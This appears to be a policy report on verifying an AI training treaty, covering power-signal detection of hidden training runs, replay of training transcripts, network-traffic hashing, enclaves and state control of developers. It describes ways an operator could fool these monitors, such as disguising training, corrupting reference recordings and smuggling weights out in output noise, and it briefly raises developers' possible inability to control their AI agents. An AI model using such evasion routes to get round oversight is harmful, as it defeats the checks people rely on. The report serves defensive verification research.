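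| Yearly growth in computing power | Half of computing power carries it | 90% carries it | 99% carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| 30% | 17 months | 4.7 years | 9.5 years |
| None | 3.1 years | 10 years | 21 years |

These times are counted from when the mechanism ships. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in under two years. If that took two years and building it into a new generation of chips took two more, chips with the mechanism would provide half the world's computing power about 4.6 years after the work began, even with 2.5-fold growth. Location software avoids most of this delay on chips that can already run it.

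The percentages also understate the problem, because growth reduces the old chips' share of the total but not their number. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents when the mechanism ships, about 10 million of them will remain after three years and 2 million after ten. By the earlier estimate, a treaty meant to prevent anyone from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year could allow only about 8,000 untracked chips. Retirement alone would take 35 years to reduce the old stock to that number, and retired chips still work unless destroyed. Governments would therefore have to guard, retrofit or destroy old chips, regardless of what they built into new ones.

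### Milestones and delays

The most useful milestone would be for expert teams from both countries to have months of physical access to a device and fail to extract its key or falsify its records. Each government would then have a reason to rely on it. The next milestone would be a pilot in which a device that could be fitted to existing chips ran in a working data centre without leaking weights. Adoption on chips inside the United States and on Huawei's chips would matter more to a treaty than further tracking of American exports.

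Some delays would hurt the prospects for a treaty. The Commerce Department could let audits satisfy the Chip Security Act indefinitely, and Nvidia could leave its own requirement without a start date. Location checks would then stay voluntary for most owners, even though they are the easiest mechanism to introduce. A slow start on retrofit devices would be worse, because at current growth the stock of chips that needs them becomes 2.5 times larger with each year of delay.

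## Detecting hidden training from physical signals

Chips with built-in verification would take years to replace the ones already in use. Inspectors could fit power meters and current probes to existing data centres much sooner, and Baker and colleagues include such sensors among their layers of verification. Between June and November 2026, researchers published four studies of whether power, current and similar readings can reveal a hidden training run. These studies are some of the first direct tests of the workload assumption, that verifiers can tell forbidden from permitted computing.

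### Why measure from outside the chip

Nvidia's AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use, but these readings pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that a dishonest operator could fake them. If the verifier instead clamps its own probe around the chip's power cable, the operator can change the reading only by changing what the chip does. But inspectors need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to monitor it continuously on site.

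A sensitive probe can also expose confidential information. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design of AI models, and in some cases their weights or users' text. A probe that samples less often would presumably reveal less of this information, and it might still be accurate enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

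Total energy might seem the obvious thing to measure, because every operation uses some:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes cooling and the power a chip draws when idle. A meter shows only the total, and the energy per operation is not constant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it varied about 25-fold on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the precision of the arithmetic. The same power reading is therefore compatible with very different amounts of computing. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done at its declared precision. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster at lower precision.)

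Verifiers can do much better if they can also re-run the declared work and measure its energy use. In the most favourable case, this reduced the possible hidden work to about 6% of the chip's capacity. If the same share applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, it would still allow a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about two days. Total energy is therefore useful for detecting very large violations, but poorly suited to enforcing a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

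### The rhythm of a training run

Moment-to-moment changes in power are more informative. In each step of conventional training, the chips compute changes to the weights and then exchange them, drawing less power during the exchange. All the chips do this together, so the whole data centre's power draw rises and falls regularly, about once a second.

Grid engineers already treat this rhythm as a problem. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing it, reports that large clusters may drop 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing for 100,000 H100s at about 67 megawatts. It also cites measurements in which the swings repeated at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds, so a verifier would have to search a range of frequencies.

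Total power draw varies less in inference than in training because users send their requests at different times. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), chips serving a language model shift rapidly between reading prompts, generating text and waiting. Across many chips, the resulting rises and falls in power partly cancel out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity spare at its peaks and inference left about 21%.

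A site's power use is much less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is not enough by itself to identify a site as an AI data centre.

### Classifiers and signature checks

Verifiers can analyse these signals with a classifier or a signature check. A classifier is trained on labelled recordings of both permitted and forbidden work, and raises an alarm when a new recording looks like training. A signature check is built only from recordings of the operator's declared work, made on the operator's own chips, and raises an alarm when a chip does something else. A signature check's alarm therefore shows that the work doesn't match the declaration, but not that it looks like training.

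Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier using nine of the readings that chips report about themselves, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with at most eight chips working together. The classifier separated training from other work with 98% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. It also performed well on types of chip absent from its training data, which matters because a verifier would encounter new chips every year. The method assumes that the readings are genuine, so it depends on tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist.

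Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by clamping an external probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 published language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Labelling everything as training would have been 55% accurate. The clearest sign of training was that the chip drew less current while updating the weights than during the rest of the training step.

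These recordings are limited because their inference consisted only of reading prompts, while a real AI service also generates text, which uses the chip differently. In both studies, disguising the training lowered detection in some tests. Even after learning from other disguises, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% of training under the hardest new disguise.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check in November, a method that needs no examples of disguised training. The study used one H200 GPU, a small model with 168 million weights, and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor compared each five-second stretch of current with recordings of declared work, and raised an alarm when at least three of five overlapping stretches did not resemble those recordings. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training, each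 lasting between five seconds and four minutes, hidden among declared inference. The monitor found all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Kimpson also ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One labelled all of the prompt reading as training. The other labelled only 2.4% of it as training but completely missed one of the hidden runs. The workloads and measuring equipment differed from the originals, so these results do not show that signature checks are better in general. They do suggest that a classifier can be very accurate on its own team's data but unreliable in new settings, such as an inspection of another country's data centre.

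The weak point of the signature check is its reference recording. If someone corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. Recordings also become outdated quickly. With a short reference from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, so inspectors would need to record over several sessions, and probably again whenever the operator changed its services.

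A small group of people does this research. Kulp and Baker contributed to the RAND proposal for layered verification, and Rahman works at MIRI, which wrote the most detailed draft treaty, so all three have reason to hope that detection works. But they report their failures in detail, and outsiders can check much of the work because Kimpson and Gargiulo have published their recordings and Rahman and Tajdari have published their code.

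### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable for a single chip. For a site where a separate monitor watches each chip, the number of alarms is:

alarms per hour = number of chips ÷ hours between alarms on one chip

With 100,000 chips, this gives about 11,000 alarms an hour. No inspectorate could investigate that many, and a real violation would be lost among them.

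The figure is extremely uncertain because it rests on one alarm. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate as low as one in 350 hours or as high as one every hour and a half. The site would then have anywhere from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour. The test was also easy, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of it. The one false alarm came while the chip was idle. There were no alarms during the half hour of declared inference, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour on a busy chip.

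Even the most optimistic of these numbers is far from what a treaty would need. For a site with 100,000 chips to average one false alarm a day, each chip could raise one only about every 270 years. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would have to watch, for example, 1,000 chips for 300 days without a false alarm.

A classifier would have the same problem. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly flag about 990 of them in any half minute, at the error rates they measured. It would also flag about 3,000 chips that weren't training, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

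These calculations treat each chip separately, but a large training run uses many chips at once for days, so a verifier can pool their signals. For example, it could ignore an alarm unless at least three of the eight chips in a server raised one at the same time. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds and the chips' errors were independent, this rule would cut the 11,000 alarms an hour to about one every two days.

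Alarms from different chips are probably not independent, though, because a software update or a change in what users ask for would affect thousands of chips together. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of an idle chip's readings one day and 9% the next, which suggests that conditions can shift for a whole day. If they shifted for all the chips on a site together, requiring several alarms at once would not help much.

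A meter for the whole building can also pool the chips' signals, since it measures their total power. When 10,000 chips work in step, their shared power swings add up to 10,000 times one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations grow only about 100-fold. The verifier then has one signal to watch instead of 10,000.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter of this kind in October. Their method divides the power record into short overlapping sections and measures how strong each frequency is in each section. It then looks for a rhythm that persists while drifting slowly, as real training does when hardware overheats or a network slows down. Each possible path through the frequencies gets a score:

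score = average strength along the path − penalty for jumps in frequency

Training produces a path with a high score, whereas the scattered fluctuations of inference don't. The method found at least 96% of unhidden training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Electricity billing meters are far too slow, but suitable meters are not unusual.

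A 1% chance of a false alarm in every five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day, which brought the rate down to about 0.1%. Under those conditions, they caught at least 87% of even the best-hidden runs. In a small experiment on a real chip, an operator hiding a run needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the runs that escaped.

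The speed of detection matters as well as the final percentage caught. For the best-hidden runs, the method had caught 44% after one hour and 75% after six. By the earlier breakout estimates, 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, or perhaps fourteen if hiding nearly doubles the work. The method would catch many violators before they finished, but governments would have only hours to respond. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes the same chips about a month, a day's delay in detection would matter much less.

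A building-wide meter is also best at finding training that uses much of the building's power. In the main simulations, the forbidden run used 90% of the power available for AI. The method still worked at 20%, but a run on 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips would use only 1% and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Verifiers could install a meter for about every thousand chips. If each meter kept the 0.1% false-alarm rate, 100 meters would together produce a false alarm about every ten days, which inspectors could handle. Researchers would first have to show that the method works on groups of that size.

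### Where the evidence runs out

The building-wide results come entirely from simulation. The simulation's model of training comes from Ko and Zhu (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025), who based it on published measurements but could not test it properly because companies keep the power records of large data centres secret. Kimpson and colleagues had to write their own model of inference and have not compared it with real measurements, so the false-alarm rate they calculated from it may be badly wrong for a real AI service. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the lack of real data on these power swings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) has begun to publish detailed power recordings of AI chips, but a few public recordings can't replace measurements from a working data centre.

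The experiments on single chips don't fill this gap, because a chip that trains a model alone never waits for other chips. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%. The large swings that a building's meter should pick up appear only when many chips work together, so accuracy on one chip is weak evidence of accuracy for a building. The most useful next experiment would put an external meter on a real training cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but do not yet have the hardware.

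The largest model trained in these studies had 70 billion weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions. Larger models may be easier to detect, because training them takes more chips and more communication between them. The studies also used only Nvidia chips. A treaty would have to cover Huawei's and Google's chips as well, and their signals could differ.

None of the tests comes close to the effort a government could make. Rahman and Tajdari went furthest, with five rounds in which they improved the disguises and the classifier in turn. Kimpson's hidden runs did not adapt to the monitor. A state could spend years studying a verifier's equipment before risking a violation, while the researchers could try only the disguises they thought of. It would be premature to claim that detection beats evasion until an independent, well-funded team has tried to defeat a complete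 system.

Better detection alone wouldn't establish a violation, because training is often legal. Even MIRI's draft permits smaller runs, and a meter that detects a training rhythm doesn't show how many FLOP the run will use. Estimating that would require measuring total energy, which has the weaknesses described above. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm, and so does the power management built into some chips. Kimpson's signature check raised alarms almost continuously on work that had nothing to do with AI. The alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but inspectors would still have to find out what it was. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but isn't itself evidence of a violation.

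The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 kinds of non-training work and found that 35% fell within the range of training on a standard measure, the number of operations a chip performs per byte moved to or from memory. Their classifier used changes in the readings over time to tell them apart. This works as long as training and inference are separate jobs, each with its own pattern.

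Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Developers now use this method heavily to improve models' reasoning and ability to carry out long tasks. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing. Each round may also last much longer than a second, so the usual rhythm of training could be weak or absent. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among the workloads it tested, although it would be a particular concern under a treaty that lets existing models keep running.

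Some chips in a reinforcement learning run may only generate answers. Their work is physically almost the same as serving customers, and it contributes to training only because the answers go to other chips that update the weights. A perfect current probe on one of these chips would correctly show inference. A verifier would have to find the chips that update the weights or follow the data between them to discover the training, for instance by recording network traffic and replaying part of the work.

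## Checking what a declared training run did

A weather model and a general-purpose AI model could each take 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, on the same chips and with similar power use. MIRI's draft would allow either run if inspectors approved it, because both fall between the 10²² FLOP approval threshold and the 10²⁴ FLOP ban. The inspectors would need to know which model they were approving and whether the developer then trained that model. Power and current sensors can show at most that a chip is training a model, not which one.

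### What a treaty might need to confirm

A verifier might want to confirm any of the following about a declared run:

- **Data:** whether the model learned from the declared dataset and nothing else.
- **Objective:** what the training rewarded, and how much of it was reinforcement learning.
- **Final weights:** whether the file that the developer presents came out of that run.
- **Evaluation:** whether testers measured the abilities of that same model.

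Most proposals start from a training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines this as the settings of the run, the data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With a transcript, a verifier can load one checkpoint, train on the next stretch of data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

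A true transcript of one run doesn't rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. Shavit therefore proposes that each chip log the weights in its memory at random moments, and that the developer produce a transcript that accounts for every entry.

### Re-running random segments

In outline, the check has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier a hash of the data, code and settings.
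2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each.
3. The verifier then picks segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The developer produces the files for those segments, and their hashes must match.
5. The verifier retrains each segment and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

The order matters, because a developer who knew in advance which segments the verifier would pick could do those honestly and invent the rest. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, then:

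chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false and a verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those 300 is false is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 segments, this check would require 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 128 H100s could do this in about a week.

A small violation at a large site is much harder to detect. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only about 0.08% of a year's computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. If the operator covered the gap with invented segments, 300 re-runs would have about a 21% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 3,800 for a 95% chance. Shorter segments reduce the computing needed for each re-run but require more checkpoints. At one terabyte each, which is realistic for a large model, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 10 petabytes.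 The verifier also has to check segments while the run is still going, or it will discover the violation too late.

These calculations assume that a false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. A dishonest developer would try to construct a transcript that passes, for example by joining the start of an innocent run to the end of a forbidden one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested two defences. One makes the developer derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data changes both, so the developer can't design data to steer the weights towards a chosen result. The other uses the fact that a model briefly fits recently seen data better than other data. A verifier can check for this effect at every checkpoint without retraining, and sampling 1% of the data added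 only 1.3% to the training compute.

In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, these checks detected joined runs and invented checkpoints. They were weaker against undeclared extra data, since the verifier doesn't know what to look for. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the memory test missed it, but the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and re-running the segment confirmed the cheating. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. They also found the memory effect in published models with up to a billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models.

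Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap because the model generates the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. A verifier could treat the model's recorded attempts as data and check by replay that the model produced them, but the defence based on the order of the data would no longer work.

### Rounding differences between honest runs

Running the same training program twice can produce different weights even when nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and software,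 and small differences grow as training continues.

A verifier therefore has to allow some mismatch, and a cheater can try to hide within that allowance. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the allowance by measuring how much honest re-runs differ across ten GPUs. They compare the proposed adjustments to the weights because cheating is less clear in the weights themselves. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the allowance. That attack got past each of three earlier methods, including Choi and colleagues', in at least one setting. In tests on post-training of Qwen3, a family of language models, the system added 14.3% to the computing.

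The check also wrongly rejected some honest work, at a rate below 0.5% of segments with fixed settings and averaging 0.055% in tests that reused one allowance under changed conditions. If errors were independent, an audit of 300 segments would wrongly reject at least one segment in 15% of honest runs at the 0.055% rate and in 78% at the 0.5% rate. A failed segment should therefore lead to a second re-run rather than an accusation.

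Su and colleagues designed their system for customers who pay another company to train a model. The company loses a deposit if it cheats, but that penalty would hardly deter a government seeking a decisive advantage. The design also doesn't keep the data private in a dispute.

The alternative is to fix the order of the additions so that every honest re-run matches exactly. Su and colleagues consider this hard to do in training that developers have optimised for speed, and their own method needed less than a quarter of the extra computing that an exact-replay system did. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that inference is often exactly repeatable already if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. It adds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a frontier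 model's results repeatable, apparently with little overhead. If large training runs can also be made exactly repeatable, a treaty could require it, and verifiers would no longer have to tolerate small mismatches that cheaters could exploit.

### Recording network traffic

Developers write their own transcripts, so verifiers would also like evidence the developers can't edit. Cankaya and colleagues propose fitting devices to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the traffic. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would replay the declared work to see whether it produced that traffic. By the formula above, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports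 0.1% of its records.

Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibre, so each side receives its own copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The design therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

Nobody has yet built the device, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could demonstrate it in a few months. They concentrate on traffic from AI services and leave the replay to others. The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the data centre, not to prevent the training itself. Even this is difficult, because an operator can hide information in small variations in a model's answers. At a fully used site with 200,000 GPUs, replay that tolerated rounding differences could let through about 40 megabits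 of hidden data a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

A government may not need to move a secret model out of the data centre, because it could use the model for research there and send out only short conclusions. Taps on the cables between chips might reveal the training, but Baker and colleagues list analysing that traffic as an unsolved problem.

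### A replay facility that both sides trust

Replay exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, its weights and training data, to whoever runs the check. Shavit proposes running it in a small "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. The verifier would hold only hashes of the files until the check. The developer would then bring the files into the facility, where the computers would confirm that they match the hashes, re-run the chosen segments, and release only the verdict.

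Both governments have to trust the facility. It also needs hardware that can reproduce the original run, which may mean buying the other side's chips. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order".

Cankaya and colleagues suggest replaying work on chips that neither side fully trusts, in a room where both sides control every cable in and out. A compromised chip would then have difficulty sending anything out. The two sides would still need to guard the building and block hidden radio signals, but governments have more experience with that than with proving that a chip has no backdoor. Verifiers would also have to concentrate on large or suspicious jobs, because re-running 3% of all the work at a site with 100,000 chips would keep about 3,000 chips busy all year.

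### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

Confidential computing might avoid the need for a separate facility. The chip runs the job in an encrypted area, called a secure enclave, that the machine's owner can't read. It also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, which lets outsiders check what the program will do before they send it any data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of under 5% for the extra computing required. However, the hash describes the software only at the moment the chip signed it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used version of the technology, warns that a hash signed before a break-in won't reflect it. The signature also can't be trusted if the chip's key is compromised.

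One compromise is to use the enclave only for checking. In the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), ordinary chips fine-tune the model and record hashes at the boundaries between groups of layers. An enclave later re-runs selected pieces of the computation, each small enough to fit inside it. Under a treaty, that enclave could be in the jointly guarded facility instead of in the developer's building.

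Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust any hardware. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and the verifier can check the proof quickly without learning the weights or data. However, producing the proof is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take six months, even though the image model is less than a tenth of GPT-2's size. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single step of a model with 70 billion weights would take about ten weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says cryptographic proof of training still requires research and development, which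 seems optimistic for frontier models.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this cost by proving only how well a finished model scores on a test. Their method doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it can't replace a proof of training.

| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, before any re-running |
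| Segment replay (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3, post-training only | 14.3% of training |
| Network recording (Cankaya and colleagues) | None | Not measured |
| Confidential computing (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, evaluation only | Under 5% |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, estimated from components | 131 seconds per 512-token test, plus about half an hour per model |

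None of these results comes from pre-training a frontier model. Replay is the best candidate at that scale, because the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to the training it checks.

### Certifying evaluations

A treaty could also set limits on what models can do, which would require states to trust each other's test results. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work.

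Researchers have made the most progress on secrecy. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a trial in which outside organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that Google couldn't see, while the testers couldn't see the model's weights. Both sides checked the signed hash of the software in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, then sent in their encrypted files. Each side's protection depended on the cloud provider not colluding with a hardware maker. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the testers had to trust that no hardware maker would help Google. That trust is reasonable for a commercial benchmark, but if the Chinese government were asked to run its best model on American chips, it would have to trust that the US government couldn't compel the chipmaker to help.

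The developer can commit to a hash of the final weights to show that the tested model is the one it trained and deployed. The verifier then checks that the same hash appears at the end of training, during the test and in the deployed service. MIRI notes that this could catch a developer who submits a weaker model for testing. One check isn't enough, because the developer could switch models afterwards. Network recordings might help, since a verifier could replay randomly chosen customer requests on the tested weights.

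The method from Liang and colleagues also ties a score to particular weights. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. However, the proof covers a rounded copy of the weights, which may behave slightly differently from the deployed model. The developer also learns the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit.

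Even identical weights don't guarantee identical abilities, because the operator may give the deployed model tools, different instructions or more time per problem than it had in the test. The tests are also immature. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Finding a dangerous ability is conclusive, but not finding one may only mean that the test wasn't good enough.

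### Rules about purpose

Verifiers can read data and objectives from a genuine transcript, but not what the developer intends to do with the model. A model that finds software flaws could help its owner repair them or attack other countries. The training might be identical in both cases, in which case replaying it would not reveal the intended use.

Treaty drafters would have to base rules on something measurable instead of a training run's purpose. Shavit gives the example of a rule that if a developer uses reinforcement learning and more than a set amount of computing to train a model to write code, the model must not exceed a set score on a chosen test. A verifier could check both parts, but the rule would still catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

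The weather model is an easier case because its data and outputs look nothing like those of a language model. But AI chips also run conventional climate simulations and other work that involves no training, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from a chip's memory which jobs should be exempt. An operator could label a forbidden run as a simulation, so the exempt jobs would need checking too.

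### Whether inspectors can replace unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They remained hopeful because governments could often send people in person where the technology wasn't ready. MIRI's draft relies on this kind of physical access.

Inspectors are well suited to some tasks. They can count chips, guard a replay facility, and watch an engineer copy the final weights onto the machine used for testing. They can also look for tampering, which is very hard to hide because most attacks on a chip's hardware physically damage it. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could check enough chips to give a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise Shavit's estimate to about 2,300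 inspectors.

Inspectors under Shavit's proposal would read logs that today's chips don't keep. Without those logs, an inspector can read the training code but can't tell whether the chips ran it, because a chip looks the same whether its program is permitted or forbidden. The inspector needs a reliable record of the run and a way to replay parts of it. People can secure a replay facility before the cryptography is ready, but they can't replay the computation by hand.

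Giving inspectors more access also reduces secrecy, since an inspector who can read a model's weights can copy them. Cryptography matters mainly because it could let a verifier check some things without that risk. If governments wanted an agreement before the cryptography was ready, they could rely on inspectors and a jointly guarded replay facility, but each would have to accept a greater chance of losing its most valuable models to the other.

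## Whether governments control their own developers

A treaty with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would depend on each government to police its own territory, because foreign inspectors would miss small clusters. The control assumption, that governments can make their developers comply, combines four claims:

- **Legal authority:** the government can lawfully forbid a training run and punish whoever carries it out.
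- **Knowledge:** the government finds out what developers are doing while it can still act.
- **Power to stop:** developers obey the government's orders, or it can shut down their chips.
- **Developers' own control:** a company that means to obey can keep its own AI systems from breaking the rules.

A treaty needs all four. A strict law is of little use to a government that doesn't know what its companies are training. A company can't keep a promise about what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by using websites) will do if it can't control them.

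### What treaties require of governments

Treaties normally bind states, not companies, so each state has to write its obligations into domestic law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a typical example. Each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids, back the ban with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to its citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the convention's inspectors.

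A government can take years to apply a treaty to its own companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention doesn't give. The three-year delay did little harm for chemical weapons, but a treaty on AI could be out of date after a delay that long.

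International law also limits a state's responsibility for its companies. Under rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own officials and for companies that act on its instructions or under its control. It isn't automatically responsible for what a company does on its own initiative, but it may still owe other states *due diligence*, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm from its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine damage to British warships. The court didn't decide who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to give a warning.

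A government that inspects its companies conscientiously meets a due diligence standard even if it misses a secret training run and the forbidden model gets built. MIRI's draft forbids parties to permit large runs, so a government could argue that it did not permit a run it never knew about. Drafters could instead treat any forbidden run on a state's territory as a breach by that state. Governments would then have a strong reason to look for violations, but a government that found one late would also have a reason not to report it.

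### American law and the White House accord

Congress could limit training runs under its power over interstate commerce, but it hasn't. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states are writing their own AI rules without a comprehensive federal law in place. Ratifying a treaty would take 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they would need at least 11 Republicans. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make it uncertain whether any law passes.

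The main federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board oversight committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

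CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The dates make the accord easier to check, but a company that misses one breaks no law. The accord also sets no limit on training, so even full compliance would not implement a treaty.

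The government's knowledge of AI models also depends on developers' goodwill. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give agencies up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, mainly to test hacking ability. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers can decline, and the tests come after training has finished. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has most of the government's expertise in testing frontier models, also works through voluntary agreements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who know how to evaluate a model can't give orders, while the agencies with that power lack specialists.

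The US government previously had a stronger tool. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

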